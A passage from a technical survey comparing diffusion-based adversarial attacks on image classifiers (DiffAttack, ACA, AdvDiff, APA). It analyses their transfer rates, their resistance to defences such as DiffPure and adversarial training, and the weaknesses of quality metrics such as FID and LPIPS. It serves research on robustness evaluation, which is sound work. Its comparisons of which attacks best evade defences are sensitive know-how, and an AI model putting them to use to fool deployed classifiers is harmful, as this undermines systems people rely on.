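The AdvDiff and ScoreAdv papers each test both kinds of attack on the same classifiers, but the attacks they compare differ in more than the starting point. In the AdvDiff paper, DiffAttack inverts pictures generated by the diffusion model instead of real photographs. This makes the content comparable, but it removes the main advantage of an inverted start, which is a real picture with a known label. The table gives the results with ResNet-50 as the target. Precision is the share of pictures whose features resemble those of real ones.

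| Attack | Start | Success rate | Seconds per image | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random noise | – | – | 12.3 | 0.94 |
| AdvDiff, targeted | Random noise | 99.8% | 9.2 | 16.2 | 0.90 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | Random noise | 99.5% | 9.6 | 22.8 | 0.85 |
| DiffAttack | Inverted picture | 92.8% | 28.2 | 20.5 | 0.83 |

DiffAttack is untargeted, so the closer comparison is with the untargeted version of AdvDiff, which succeeds more often at about the same image quality. This version is also three times as fast, but less because it starts from random noise than because it never computes a derivative through the diffusion network, which DiffAttack does 30 times. Starting from noise by itself saves only the time spent on inversion and the tuning that goes with it, which is about half of the total for ACA.

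In the ScoreAdv paper, Huang and Tang tested the attacks on ten classifiers, using four of them in turn as the surrogate that the attacks were optimized against. For each surrogate, AdvDiff's average success rate on the other nine classifiers was 3 to 4 percentage points higher than DiffAttack's. AdvDiff's own results differ by more than that between the ScoreAdv and AdvDiff papers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Inception-v3 mislabels 47.2% of AdvDiff's images in the ScoreAdv paper. In the AdvDiff paper, it mislabels 14.9% with the targeted version and 42.7% with the untargeted one.

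All of these success rates may include images that don't show the requested class. On handwritten digits, where Dai and colleagues did ask people, about 10% of the judgements of AdvDiff's images were that the label had flipped, compared with 43% for the GAN attack. Similar errors could change the ranking on ImageNet. DiffAttack would overtake AdvDiff on ResNet-50 if 10% of AdvDiff's images had the wrong label and all of DiffAttack's had the right one, though neither can be assumed.

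Random starts allow more variety than photographs because new noise can give a new bird, pose and background every time, while each photograph yields only versions of itself. The variety is still limited to what the generator can produce. Dai and colleagues measure variety by recall, the share of real pictures whose features fall within the range of the generated ones. AdvDiff has a recall of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the unattacked model, so the attack doesn't seem to reduce variety. They also take a rise in recall as a sign of flipped labels, but it could equally come from more variety within the right class.

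Chen and colleagues come closest to changing only the use of a photograph, in an experiment on adversarial training with AdvDiffuser. They trained classifiers for the small CIFAR-10 images on adversarial examples made from photographs, from random noise alone, or both, and then measured accuracy under other attacks:

| Attack on the trained classifier | With photographs | From noise alone | Both |
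|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 61.2% | 67.0% |
| Pixel changes, L∞ limit of 8/255 | 8.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% |
| Pixel changes, L2 limit of 1 | 7.8% | 25.4% | 13.6% |
| JPEG-based changes | 3.0% | 17.6% | 8.6% |
| Colour changes | 39.0% | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Changes with a perceptual limit | 35.6% | 30.2% | 30.6% |
| Small spatial distortions | 1.5% | 6.8% | 2.4% |

Training on examples made from noise alone gives better protection against four of the six attacks, but accuracy on clean images is about 20 points lower. Wrong labels could explain part of that loss, because a classifier trained on a robin labelled "goldfinch" learns a mistake. The generated pictures may also differ from real ones in other ways. Training a classifier on unattacked generated pictures would help separate these causes. The loss can be avoided, at least on simple images. When Dai and colleagues trained a digit classifier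 on AdvDiff's examples, its clean accuracy stayed at about 99%, and its accuracy under AdvDiff rose from 7.9% to 32.0%.

An inverted start is better for testing a classifier on a given set of photographs, because the tester knows the labels and can compare accuracy on the same pictures before and after the attack. A random start is better for finding failures that the test set doesn't contain, or for fields such as medicine where photographs are hard to collect. However, the success rate from a random start measures how the classifier behaves on generated pictures, which may differ from the pictures it will be used on.

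Research on medical image segmentation, in which a model outlines organs or tumours, suggests that a search over initial noise should stay close to what the generator normally produces. In *Diffusion-Based Native Adversarial Synthesis for Enhanced Medical Segmentation Generalization*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) optimize the initial noise to find difficult images within the diffusion model's usual range. Training on these images consistently improved the segmentation models, while training on images made difficult by attack perturbations made them worse.

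## How well the images fool unseen and defended classifiers

Attackers rarely have the weights of a real system's classifier, so researchers judge these attacks mainly by transfer, which is how often images made using one classifier, the surrogate, fool a different one. In 2023, DiffAttack and ACA both beat most of the attacks they were compared with. The size of their advantage depends on the surrogate, the target and how much the image is allowed to change.

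### The results from 2023

Chen and colleagues tested DiffAttack on the ImageNet-compatible dataset, 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. They shrank the photographs from 299 to 224 pixels square because Stable Diffusion could not handle the original size. They tested eleven classifiers: five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and two Mixers, which have no attention layers.

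With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the other ten classifiers correctly labelled an average of 39.2% of DiffAttack's images, compared with 89.0% of the clean photographs (89.4% with ResNet-50 included). The table shows the results by type of classifier, with VGG-19, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 grouped as older convolutional networks.

| Attack | Older convolutional networks | ConvNeXt | Transformers | Mixers | All ten | FID |
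|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 97.0% | 94.5% | 79.5% | 89.0% | 57.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 23.0% | 57.8% | 68.4% | 48.8% | 49.8% | 81.2 |
| S²I-FGSM | 11.5% | 44.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% | 40.9% | 79.8 |
| NCF | 37.8% | 78.3% | 71.2% | 50.7% | 57.8% | 70.9 |
| DiffAttack | 26.1% | 41.0% | 46.8% | 42.6% | 39.2% | 62.6 |

DiffAttack beats S²I-FGSM, the best pixel attack here, by less than 2 points overall. S²I-FGSM does much better against the older convolutional networks, which resemble ResNet-50, while DiffAttack does much better against the less similar transformers.

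The same pattern appears when the surrogate is ViT-B, a transformer. S²I-FGSM reduces the accuracy of DeiT-B, a close relative of ViT-B, to 10.7%, compared with 22.4% for DiffAttack. Against ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, S²I-FGSM reduces accuracy only to 63.1%, while DiffAttack reduces it to 41.7%. The pattern is weaker with DeiT-B as the surrogate, where S²I-FGSM also does slightly better than DiffAttack against most of the convolutional networks.

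Chen and colleagues tested ACA on the same dataset but compared it only with other unrestricted attacks, which mostly change colours, textures or shapes. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ACA fooled nine other classifiers 59.5% of the time on average. The next best attack, the colour attack NCF, averaged 41.9%. NCF did about as well as ACA against MobileNet-v2 and ResNet-152, but it fooled the transformer Swin-B only 19.8% of the time, compared with 51.9% for ACA.

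ACA's success rate varies unusually little across classifiers and surrogates. It lies between 51.9% and 69.3% on the nine classifiers, and its average ranges from 54.4% to 59.5% across four surrogates. DiffAttack depends more on the surrogate. Its images reduce the other classifiers' average accuracy to 22.2% when the surrogate is ConvNeXt, but only to 65.4% when it is Inception-v3.

ACA may find weaknesses that most classifiers share, or changing z_T may alter the image so much that many classifiers would make mistakes whatever the direction of the change. The reconstruction baseline of 7.4% errors can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because it leaves z_T unchanged. A better baseline would add a random change of the same size to z_T and count the errors. The direction must matter to some extent, since the surrogates mislabel about 90% of the images.

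### Comparing DiffAttack with ACA

An accuracy of 39.2% means that the classifiers mislabelled 60.8% of DiffAttack's images, which looks almost the same as ACA's 59.5%. The two figures aren't comparable, for several reasons:

- **Targets.** Only MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3, ViT-B and Swin-B appear among the unseen classifiers in both experiments.
- **Image preparation.** Inception-v3 mislabels 19.5% of the clean photographs in the DiffAttack paper and 4.8% in the ACA paper. It normally takes 299-pixel images, so DiffAttack's smaller format probably put it at a disadvantage before any attack.
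- **Metric.** One paper gives accuracy and the other gives success. Both count photographs that a classifier already got wrong, so the differences on clean photographs carry over into the results.

Both papers include NCF, so it gives a rough check on how comparable their results are. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the error rates it causes on MobileNet-v2, ViT-B and Swin-B differ by less than 4 points between the papers. On Inception-v3 the error rate is 47.4% in one paper and 33.6% in the other, as expected from the difference on clean images.

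On the four shared targets, DiffAttack raises the average error rate from 10.8% to 63.4%, and ACA raises it from 7.3% to 58.9%. The increases are similar, at 52.6 and 51.6 points, so the results in the original papers don't show that either attack is stronger.

ACA matches or beats DiffAttack in later comparisons that test both under one protocol. It is ahead in the tests that Wang and colleagues ran for HAM, though by a wide margin only with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The two are almost equal in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. ACA also changes the images much more in the HAM tests, so a small lead in transfer doesn't make it the better attack.

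Newer attacks have overtaken both ACA and DiffAttack, and APA-GC improves on DiffAttack far more than HAM or IDATA does. The APA paper is not an independent check on ACA, because its ACA success rates match those in the ACA paper to the last decimal. Jiang and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the attack again.

### Results on birds and cars

ImageNet's categories are broad, and many of them look nothing alike. Chen and colleagues also tried DiffAttack on 1,000 photographs from CUB-200-2011, where the classifier has to name the species of a bird, and 1,000 from Stanford Cars, where it has to name the model of a car. They used three related classifiers, each in turn as the surrogate, and measured the average accuracy of the other two:

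| Dataset and surrogate | DiffAttack | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 18.0% | 18.3% (NCF) |
| Birds, SENet154 | 52.6% | 15.5% (NCF) |
| Birds, SE-ResNet101 | 25.3% | 14.8% (NCF) |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 14.1% | 25.1% (S²I-FGSM) |
| Cars, SENet154 | 34.9% | 24.1% (PI-FGSM) |
| Cars, SE-ResNet101 | 16.8% | 18.8% (S²I-FGSM) |

DiffAttack is the best attack in only three of the six cases, though its paper describes the results as strong generalization. With SENet154 on birds, it is weaker than five of the six other attacks.

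NCF's success on birds makes sense because plumage colour helps identify a species. NCF does worse on cars, which come in any colour. An attack that changes what a classifier relies on for a particular task can therefore beat a more general one.

### What the diffusion model adds

The two papers explain transfer differently. The DiffAttack paper attributes it to broad changes that survive denoising and to the diffusion model acting as a second recognizer. The second explanation has little support, since the cross-attention loss, which is meant to fool the diffusion model, hardly improves transfer.

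In the ACA paper, Chen and colleagues argue that natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface that the generator has learned, and that every classifier has to fit the same surface. Moving an image along this surface should therefore make it difficult for classifiers of any architecture. They add that the diffusion model's self-attention layers may make its images more effective against transformers.

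The best available test is the ablation that changes pixels instead of a latent, for the same number of iterations and with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The average accuracy of the ten other classifiers is 74.5% without the diffusion model and 66.5% with it, leaving out the cross-attention loss. Almost all of this difference comes from classifiers that are unlike the surrogate:

| Target classifiers | Changed pixels | Changed latent |
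|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 88.3% | 77.9% |
| Four transformers | 86.6% | 74.2% |
| Two Mixers | 65.4% | 56.7% |
| Four classifiers with adversarial training | 68.0% | 46.9% |

Self-attention can't be the main explanation, because ConvNeXt and the Mixers have no self-attention layers and the diffusion model still lowers their accuracy by about 9 to 10 points, nearly as much as the 12 points for the transformers. All of these networks begin by cutting the picture into patches, whereas the older networks slide small filters across it. Patches may make a classifier less sensitive to the fine patterns that pixel attacks are good at producing, but this experiment doesn't test that.

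The comparison also makes the diffusion model look more useful than a stronger pixel attack would, because the one used is basic. With the same surrogate and pixel limit, S²I-FGSM reduces average accuracy to 67.8%, MI-FGSM to 60.6% and PI-FGSM, which spreads its changes over patches, to 58.4%. The last two lower accuracy more than the full version of DiffAttack (65.4%), but their FIDs of 80.5 and 92.5 are much worse than its 62.3.

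Broader changes don't always transfer better when the attack works through a latent. IDATA's success rate fell by 2 to 3 points when it changed only the coarse part of the latent, and LTA transferred better without its smoothing step. But restricting IDATA to coarse changes and smoothing LTA's changes also reduced how much the picture changed, so these results don't rule out that broader changes help transfer. They suggest that the amount of change matters at least as much as how broad it is.

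### Whether larger changes explain the transfer

An unrestricted attack might transfer well simply because it may change the image more. Chen and colleagues address this by comparing DiffAttack with combinations of pixel attacks, using VGG-19 as the surrogate. They also run DiffAttack without its structure controls, which raises its FID closer to that of the combinations.

| Attack | Average accuracy of ten other classifiers | FID |
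|---|---|---|
| S²I-FGSM | 49.0% | 82.9 |
| S²I-FGSM with momentum | 31.4% | 100.0 |
| S²I-FGSM with momentum and random resizing | 26.2% | 104.5 |
| Five pixel methods combined | 28.4% | 114.7 |
| DiffAttack | 38.2% | 63.9 |
| DiffAttack without structure controls | 25.5% | 96.2 |

The combined pixel attacks transfer clearly better than standard DiffAttack. DiffAttack without structure controls transfers slightly better than the best combination and still has a lower FID. Chen and colleagues conclude that DiffAttack is the stronger attack at equal FID.

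Images with equal FID may still have changed by different amounts, however, because a generator can rearrange a scene and keep it looking natural. Without the structure controls, some images may no longer show the labelled object clearly, and the classifiers' answers for them would still count as errors. A few such images could account for the 0.7-point lead in accuracy.

LPIPS is a fairer test because it compares each image with its own original. Chen and colleagues report similar LPIPS values for S²I-FGSM and DiffAttack with nine surrogates. Accuracy in this table is again the average for the ten other classifiers.

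| Surrogate | S²I-FGSM accuracy | S²I-FGSM LPIPS | DiffAttack accuracy | DiffAttack LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.9% | 0.157 | 39.2% | 0.137 |
| VGG-19 | 49.0% | 0.155 | 38.2% | 0.150 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 50.5% | 0.157 | 40.5% | 0.138 |
| Inception-v3 | 67.8% | 0.137 | 65.4% | 0.126 |
| ConvNeXt | 20.5% | 0.159 | 22.2% | 0.154 |
| Swin-B | 41.1% | 0.114 | 38.8% | 0.138 |
| ViT-B | 32.4% | 0.177 | 32.2% | 0.152 |
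| DeiT-B | 25.7% | 0.166 | 31.2% | 0.146 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 48.6% | 0.154 | 46.8% | 0.143 |

DiffAttack transfers better than this pixel attack with seven of the nine surrogates, and its LPIPS is lower with eight. Larger image changes, at least as measured by LPIPS, therefore don't explain its lead. But the lead averages only 2.4 points and comes mostly from VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2. The combined pixel attacks, which are stronger baselines, have no matching LPIPS value.

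The choice of surrogate matters more than the choice between these two attacks. With either attack, replacing Inception-v3 with ConvNeXt as the surrogate lowers the other classifiers' average accuracy by more than 40 points.

Chen and colleagues also tested attacks that train a GAN once and then use it to alter any photograph, which takes about 0.01 seconds per picture. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the strongest of them transfers less well than DiffAttack, reducing average accuracy to 50.2% rather than 38.2%. It also changes the pictures far more, with an FID of 246.7, which is further evidence that distortion alone doesn't produce transfer.

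### Several surrogates at once

DiffAttack transfers better when it attacks a second surrogate classifier instead of using its cross-attention loss. Chen and colleagues also ran S²I-FGSM against the same pairs of surrogates. The averages exclude the surrogates.

| Surrogates | S²I-FGSM accuracy | S²I-FGSM FID | DiffAttack accuracy | DiffAttack FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 and ResNet-50 | 38.0% | 84.7 | 27.1% | 62.1 |
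| VGG-19 and Swin-B | 34.4% | 83.1 | 27.6% | 64.2 |
| VGG-19 and CLIP | 41.4% | 84.6 | 37.3% | 64.6 |
| VGG-19 and Mixer-L/16 | 37.5% | 83.9 | 34.1% | 64.3 |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B | 23.9% | 79.6 | 24.0% | 63.6 |

DiffAttack leads by 11 points with the first pair of surrogates but has no lead with the last. If the diffusion model mainly helps against unfamiliar architectures, it should help least when the surrogates include both convolutional networks and transformers. The last pair fits this idea, but VGG-19 and Swin-B fit it less well, because they also cover both types and DiffAttack still leads by 7 points. DiffAttack's images have a much lower FID in every case, so it keeps an advantage in appearance even where its transfer is no better.

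A second surrogate doesn't help every attack. Adding CLIP to VGG-19 leaves NCF's results almost unchanged and makes PI-FGSM transfer slightly less well.

### Where the attacks fall short

Both attacks fool the surrogate itself less reliably than pixel attacks do. Under DiffAttack, its remaining accuracy ranges from 1.8% (MobileNet-v2) to 16.6% (Mixer-B/16).

Attacks such as DiffAttack are weaker than pixel attacks on the surrogate classifier but stronger on unfamiliar ones, and both differences may have the same cause. In the DiffAttack paper, Chen and colleagues point to the kind of change each attack makes. Pixel attacks can overfit to one classifier with fine noise, while attacks such as DiffAttack mostly make large changes to the content. A pixel attack is faster and more reliable for someone who has the target's weights and doesn't mind visible noise.

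Targeted attacks barely transfer at all. Chen and colleagues tested them with VGG-19 as the surrogate and measured how often ten other classifiers gave the chosen label:

| Targeted attack | Success on VGG-19 | Average success on ten other classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 99.5% | 0.2% | 93.5 |
| S²I-FGSM | 91.4% | 0.6% | 82.9 |
| DiffAttack | 61.4% | 0.1% | 74.7 |
| DiffAttack, ten times the learning rate | 99.8% | 3.7% | 147.2 |

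DiffAttack's usual settings produce the chosen label on unseen classifiers no more often than random guessing, which would hit it 0.1% of the time with a thousand categories. The higher learning rate gives the best transfer of any attack in the test, but it succeeds on fewer than 4% of images, and its FID of 147.2 indicates badly distorted pictures. These attacks can make an unseen classifier mislabel an image, but they give the attacker almost no control over which wrong label it outputs.

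### Why denoised images may survive purification

When DiffPure, a defence from 2022, purifies a picture with a diffusion model, the attacker's changes should disappear along with the added noise.

Whether adversarial changes survive a denoising defence depends on their scale. Suppose the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to pixel values between 0 and 1, and a pixel attack has changed individual pixels by 0.06 in either direction, in a fine, irregular pattern. The change at each pixel is only a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Natural pictures rarely contain such patterns, so the denoiser removes the change along with the noise.

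Suppose an attack instead darkens a patch of 400 neighbouring pixels by 0.06. Averaged over the patch, the noise shrinks to 0.3/√400 = 0.015, a quarter of the change. The denoiser can then recognize the darker patch as part of the picture and will tend to keep it.

DiffAttack's optimization also includes denoising similar to that used by the DiffPure defence. Every change to the latent passes through five denoising steps before it reaches the surrogate classifier, so changes that denoising removes don't help the attack. The match isn't exact, because DiffPure may use a different diffusion model and more noise.

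Chen and colleagues tested DiffPure and an older purifier, NRP, with Inception-v3 as both surrogate and target. They report how many points of accuracy each defence restores. DiffPure restores 13.9 points against DiffAttack and 38.4 against MI-FGSM, which they take as evidence of DiffAttack's robustness. Adding these gains to the accuracy before purification changes the picture somewhat:

| Attack | No defence | After NRP | After DiffPure | Share of the lost accuracy that DiffPure restores |
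|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0% | 5.9% | 38.4% | 48% |
| S²I-FGSM | 0% | 3.2% | 47.0% | 58% |
| PI-FGSM | 0% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 27% |
| NCF | 17.4% | 28.4% | 32.2% | 23% |
| DiffAttack | 13.9% | 16.2% | 27.8% | 21% |

DiffAttack loses the smallest share of its effect to DiffPure, as the explanation predicts. But it is weaker before purification, and defenders care about the final accuracy. After DiffPure, accuracy is lower under PI-FGSM than under DiffAttack. After NRP, all three pixel attacks in the table leave accuracy lower than DiffAttack does.

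Attacks can also withstand purification without using a diffusion model. DiffPure restores only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to either NCF, which shifts the colours of whole regions, or PI-FGSM, which works in patches. The scale of the change seems to matter more than whether a denoiser produced it.

ACA's result against DiffPure is harder to interpret. An adversarially trained Inception-v3 mislabels 59.8% of ACA's images without purification and 63.7% with it. Chen and colleagues suggest that DiffPure helps the attack by lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct label. But DiffPure also raises the error rate on clean photographs from 6.8% to 15.4%, and on NCF's images from 27.4% to 39.6%. Because purification increases errors on both attacked and clean images in this set-up, the test provides little evidence about whether ACA's changes in particular survive it.

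None of these attackers takes the defence into account. An attacker who knows about DiffPure could include it in the optimization and compute gradients through it, as the pixel attack of Kang, Song and Li does. It is therefore useful, but not really necessary, for an attack to resist purification it was not designed for.

### Results against other defences

The DiffAttack paper tests eight further defences, again with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Four process the input image. HGD denoises it with a trained network, R&P resizes and pads it at random, and RS adds random noise and combines the resulting predictions. The fourth, NIPS-r3, took third place in the 2017 competition. The other four defences are adversarially trained classifiers from the Inception family.

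DiffAttack is the strongest attack against five of the eight defenses. It lowers HGD's accuracy to 62.0%, compared with 71.1% for NCF, the next best attack. PI-FGSM is stronger against NIPS-r3 (57.2%, compared with 70.0% for DiffAttack), and NCF is much stronger against RS (29.0%, compared with 52.8%).

On the four classifiers with adversarial training, average accuracy is nearly the same under DiffAttack (47.8%) and PI-FGSM (48.5%). Oddly, these defended classifiers are less accurate under DiffAttack than most of the undefended ones, which average 65.4%. The defended classifiers are closely related to the surrogate, which may outweigh any protection from their training. The comparison omits their accuracy on clean photographs, so it doesn't show how much of the loss the attack caused.

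Using ViT-B as the surrogate, Chen and colleagues tested ACA against eleven defences, including two versions of ResNet-50 that rely less on texture or more on shape. ACA's average success rate is 58.1%, compared with 31.2% for NCF and 30.4% for SAE, an attack that shifts hue and saturation. The rate is 7.4% for photographs inverted and regenerated without an attack, and 6.8% for clean photographs.

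With the same surrogate, ACA fools nine undefended classifiers an average of 58.7% of the time. The eleven defences together make almost no difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that existing defences don't work against attacks on content.

Apart from DiffPure, the defences tested in both papers date from 2017 and 2018 and were designed to counter small pixel changes. HGD, for instance, was trained to remove the noise that pixel attacks leave. The failure of these defences against redrawn images is a warning to anyone who relies on them, but it doesn't show how a stronger defence would do. Wang and colleagues claim that HAM's success rate on defended models is more than 10.5% higher than that of earlier attacks, but this result has the same limitation if those models are equally old.

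### A stronger robust classifier

Jiang and colleagues tested APA against the defences used to test ACA and added ViT-B-CvSt, a newer, adversarially trained vision transformer. Over all twelve defences, they report average success rates of 70.2% for APA-GC, 63.6% for APA-SG and 57.5% for ACA. On ViT-B-CvSt, the order is reversed. The table compares success rates on this classifier with the average for nine undefended classifiers, with ViT-B as the surrogate throughout.

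| Attack | Success on nine undefended classifiers | Success on ViT-B-CvSt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 8.4% |
| SAE | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| NCF | 35.4% | 35.8% |
| DiffPGD-MI | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| ACA | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| APA-SG | 66.2% | 45.6% |
| APA-GC | 74.8% | 42.1% |

The robust classifier cuts APA-GC's success rate by 33 points and more than halves that of DiffPGD-MI, which starts from a pixel attack. It cuts ACA's rate by only 8 points and doesn't lower the rate for either of the two colour attacks.

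A plausible explanation is that adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore small changes but not a new colour scheme or a redrawn object. APA keeps its images much closer to the originals than ACA does, so adversarial training may cover more of its changes. If so, making APA's images more faithful also made them easier to defend against. However, this evidence comes from one classifier, which differs from the other nine in more than its training. Testing several pairs of robust and ordinary classifiers, with each pair sharing a design, would show whether the pattern holds.

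Even the reduced rates are high. A classifier that mislabels 8.4% of clean photographs and 42.1% of attacked ones is unsafe to rely on, and the attacker needed no access to it.

### Training on the images and detecting them

If adversarial training fails because it covers only small changes, the obvious remedy is to train on images from diffusion attacks. Chen and colleagues propose this in the DiffAttack paper and ask whether it could make classifiers more robust without the usual loss of accuracy on clean images. One obstacle is that DiffAttack is slow.

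The AdvDiffuser experiments described earlier are only partly encouraging. Training on examples made from photographs gave little protection against pixel attacks, and training on examples made from noise alone lowered accuracy on clean images. A defender who trains on one type of attack may therefore still need separate protection against another.

A defender can also try to detect adversarial images instead of labelling them correctly. Every image from DiffAttack, ACA or APA has passed through Stable Diffusion's decoder, which may leave traces that ordinary photographs lack. The DiffAttack and ACA papers don't test a detector that looks for such traces. Such a detector would probably catch images from an attacker who isn't expecting it, but it is also a classifier, so an attacker can target it, as Pei and colleagues did with deepfake detectors.

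## Whether the content is really kept

A success rate doesn't check whether the attacked picture still shows a goldfinch. Papers on these attacks usually fill the gap with image-quality scores and phrases such as "imperceptible" or "semantically consistent". These run together four different claims:

- The image looks natural.
- It resembles the original photograph.
- It shows the same object.
- A person would give it the same label.

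An image can satisfy some of these criteria and fail others. A robin in the goldfinch's exact pose looks natural and resembles the original, but it is a different bird. A goldfinch under a green sky looks unnatural, yet people would still label it correctly. If a cat fills the foreground, most people would label the picture "cat", even though the goldfinch may still be there.

| Measure | What it compares | Claim it bears on |
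|---|---|---|
| FID | A collection of attacked images with a collection of photographs | Natural appearance of the whole collection |
| NIMA and other no-reference scores | Nothing, since they rate each image alone | Natural appearance, or appeal |
| PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS | Each attacked image with its original | Resemblance |
| CLIP score | The same two images, using CLIP's vectors | Resemblance and, indirectly, the object |
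| People's ratings of how real an image looks | Attacked images with unaltered photographs | Natural appearance |
| Labels that people give | The new label with the original one | Label |

### Why FID can't vouch for a single image

To compute FID, a standard network turns every image into 2,048 features. Each collection then has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and the score is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

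With one feature, this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature is the redness of a bird's breast, and a collection contains two goldfinches with a value of 1 and two robins with a value of 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. If an attack turns the goldfinches into robins and the robins into goldfinches, neither number changes, so the FID between the old and new collections is 0 even though every label is now wrong.

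A single bad image also has little effect on the FID of a large collection. If one image out of 1,000 moves from the mean of this feature to 5 standard deviations away, the FID rises by only about 0.0002, with the feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

In the DiffAttack paper, clean photographs have an FID of 57.8 rather than 0 because Chen and colleagues compare them with the ImageNet validation set. PerC-AL, a pixel attack that penalizes colour differences, has an FID of 57.7 when ConvNeXt is the surrogate. The altered photographs can't be closer to the originals than the originals are, so a lower FID doesn't mean that an attack has kept more of their content.

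### What LPIPS adds and what it misses

LPIPS compares each image with its own original, so it often ranks attacks differently from FID. These results from the DiffAttack paper, which used VGG-19 as the surrogate, show the difference. GAP, one of the attacks, trains a GAN to alter photographs.

| Attack | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 63.9 | 0.150 |
| NCF | 70.4 | 0.392 |
| S²I-FGSM | 82.9 | 0.155 |
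| PI-FGSM | 96.4 | 0.367 |
| GAP | 108.0 | 0.164 |

NCF is second best on FID but worst on LPIPS, while GAP is worst on FID but close to DiffAttack on LPIPS. With other surrogates too, DiffAttack's images are much closer to their originals on LPIPS than NCF's, but only about as close as S²I-FGSM's. Yet Chen and colleagues describe S²I-FGSM's noise as easy to see and DiffAttack's changes as hard to see. If they are right, LPIPS does not capture the difference that matters most to them.

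LPIPS also averages over the picture, which can hide a local change that alters the subject. Suppose the goldfinch fills 10% of the image. If the distance is 0.9 within the bird and 0.05 elsewhere, the average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. The bird may now look like another species, yet slightly softening the whole picture could give the same score and leave it recognizable as a goldfinch. LPIPS has the opposite problem with NCF, because a repainted car gets a high score but is still a car.

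Much of DiffAttack's LPIPS score may come from fine detail lost in the autoencoder rather than from the attack. Shaar and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.118 for photographs that they only encoded and decoded, compared with 0.124 for DiffAttack's images. The two procedures use different image sizes, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. The similarity scores in the SCA paper also include any loss from the autoencoder.

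The largest pixel change is even less informative. In the example described earlier, it was 0.84 for DiffAttack, much larger than the 0.063 for the pixel attacks. But an attack that changed only 0.56% of the colour values by 0.84, and left the rest unchanged, would have the same root-mean-square change as one that changed every value by 0.063. Either a few shifted outlines or a new beak could account for that many values.

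### Why a higher quality score can be a bad sign

No-reference scores use only the adversarial image, not the original, so a sharp, well-lit image of a robin gets the same score whether the attack started from a robin or a goldfinch.

Chen and colleagues used five such scores in the ACA paper. Higher is better for all of them:

| Images | NIMA | HyperIQA | MUSIQ (AVA) | MUSIQ (KonIQ) | TReS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
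| Clean photographs | 5.15 | 0.667 | 4.07 | 52.66 | 82.01 |
| Inverted and regenerated, no attack | 5.15 | 0.672 | 4.08 | 52.55 | 81.80 |
| NCF | 4.96 | 0.634 | 3.87 | 50.33 | 74.10 |
| ACA | 5.54 | 0.691 | 4.37 | 56.08 | 85.11 |

ACA's images scored better than the clean photographs on every measure. Chen and colleagues suggest that the measures were trained on collections chosen for their aesthetics that include retouched pictures, and that ACA's changes resemble retouching. They also credit Stable Diffusion's ability to produce attractive images.

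In the reconstruction baseline, regenerating the photographs hardly changes the scores, so the improvement appears only when the attack changes the initial noise. The new noise may move the result away from the particular photograph and towards the kind of picture Stable Diffusion usually makes, in which case the higher score would partly measure a loss of fidelity. Retouching that leaves the subject unchanged could also raise the score, and the scores don't show which of these happened.

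### Failures that the researchers report

The DiffAttack paper by Chen and colleagues accepts that an attack is pointless if the image loses most of its original meaning. Masking the background reduced transfer too much, so they instead invert badly distorted photographs less deeply. This is sensible for someone who wants one good adversarial image, but in an evaluation someone has to decide which images are too distorted, and a shallower inversion also weakens the attack. A fair success rate would include the adjusted images at their new settings. Chen and colleagues don't report how many photographs needed the adjustment.

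For ACA, Chen and colleagues show examples in which the main subject changes. They suspect that the automatic caption described those photographs poorly. They also present successful examples, including a hot-air balloon with a new texture under a recoloured sky and a strawberry with a somewhat different shape and colour. The researchers themselves judged that these pictures keep their meaning.

Poor captions may not explain every failure. In the SCA paper's sled example, a woman disappears from the image, although Pan and colleagues mention her in their description of the original. If the attack used that description as its prompt, the generator left her out even though the prompt included her. A second example from an earlier attack shows an object with an abnormal structure. Pan and colleagues chose both examples to show the weaknesses of rival methods, so the examples show that such failures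 happen but not how often.

Whether an attack keeps the content depends on the task. In the showcase picture from Pan and colleagues, SCA alters the lettering on a coffee cup and the pattern in the foam, and they present this as preserved meaning. That is true for a classifier that only has to identify a coffee cup, but the content has changed for a system that reads signs or labels.

### Whether people notice the changes

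There are few human studies of these attacks, and most are about how the images look. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier work on unrestricted attacks and found that many papers don't evaluate image quality at all and that others, including the DiffAttack and ACA papers, use only automatic measures. Some papers use human raters, but Fazlija and colleagues judged that none measures imperceptibility adequately. These papers typically leave out details such as attention checks or a calculation of how many participants the study needs.

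Fazlija and colleagues ran a larger study with 346 participants. It covered DiffAttack, ACA, another diffusion attack called AdvPP, and three colour attacks, one of which was NCF. About 150 of the participants rated images from the diffusion attacks. Each person went through the same steps:

1. Identify five test images for colour blindness correctly.
2. Read about common ways of modifying images, then pick the modified image in at least five of six pairs.
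3. Rate 50 clean photographs and 50 attacked images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further images check whether the person is paying attention.

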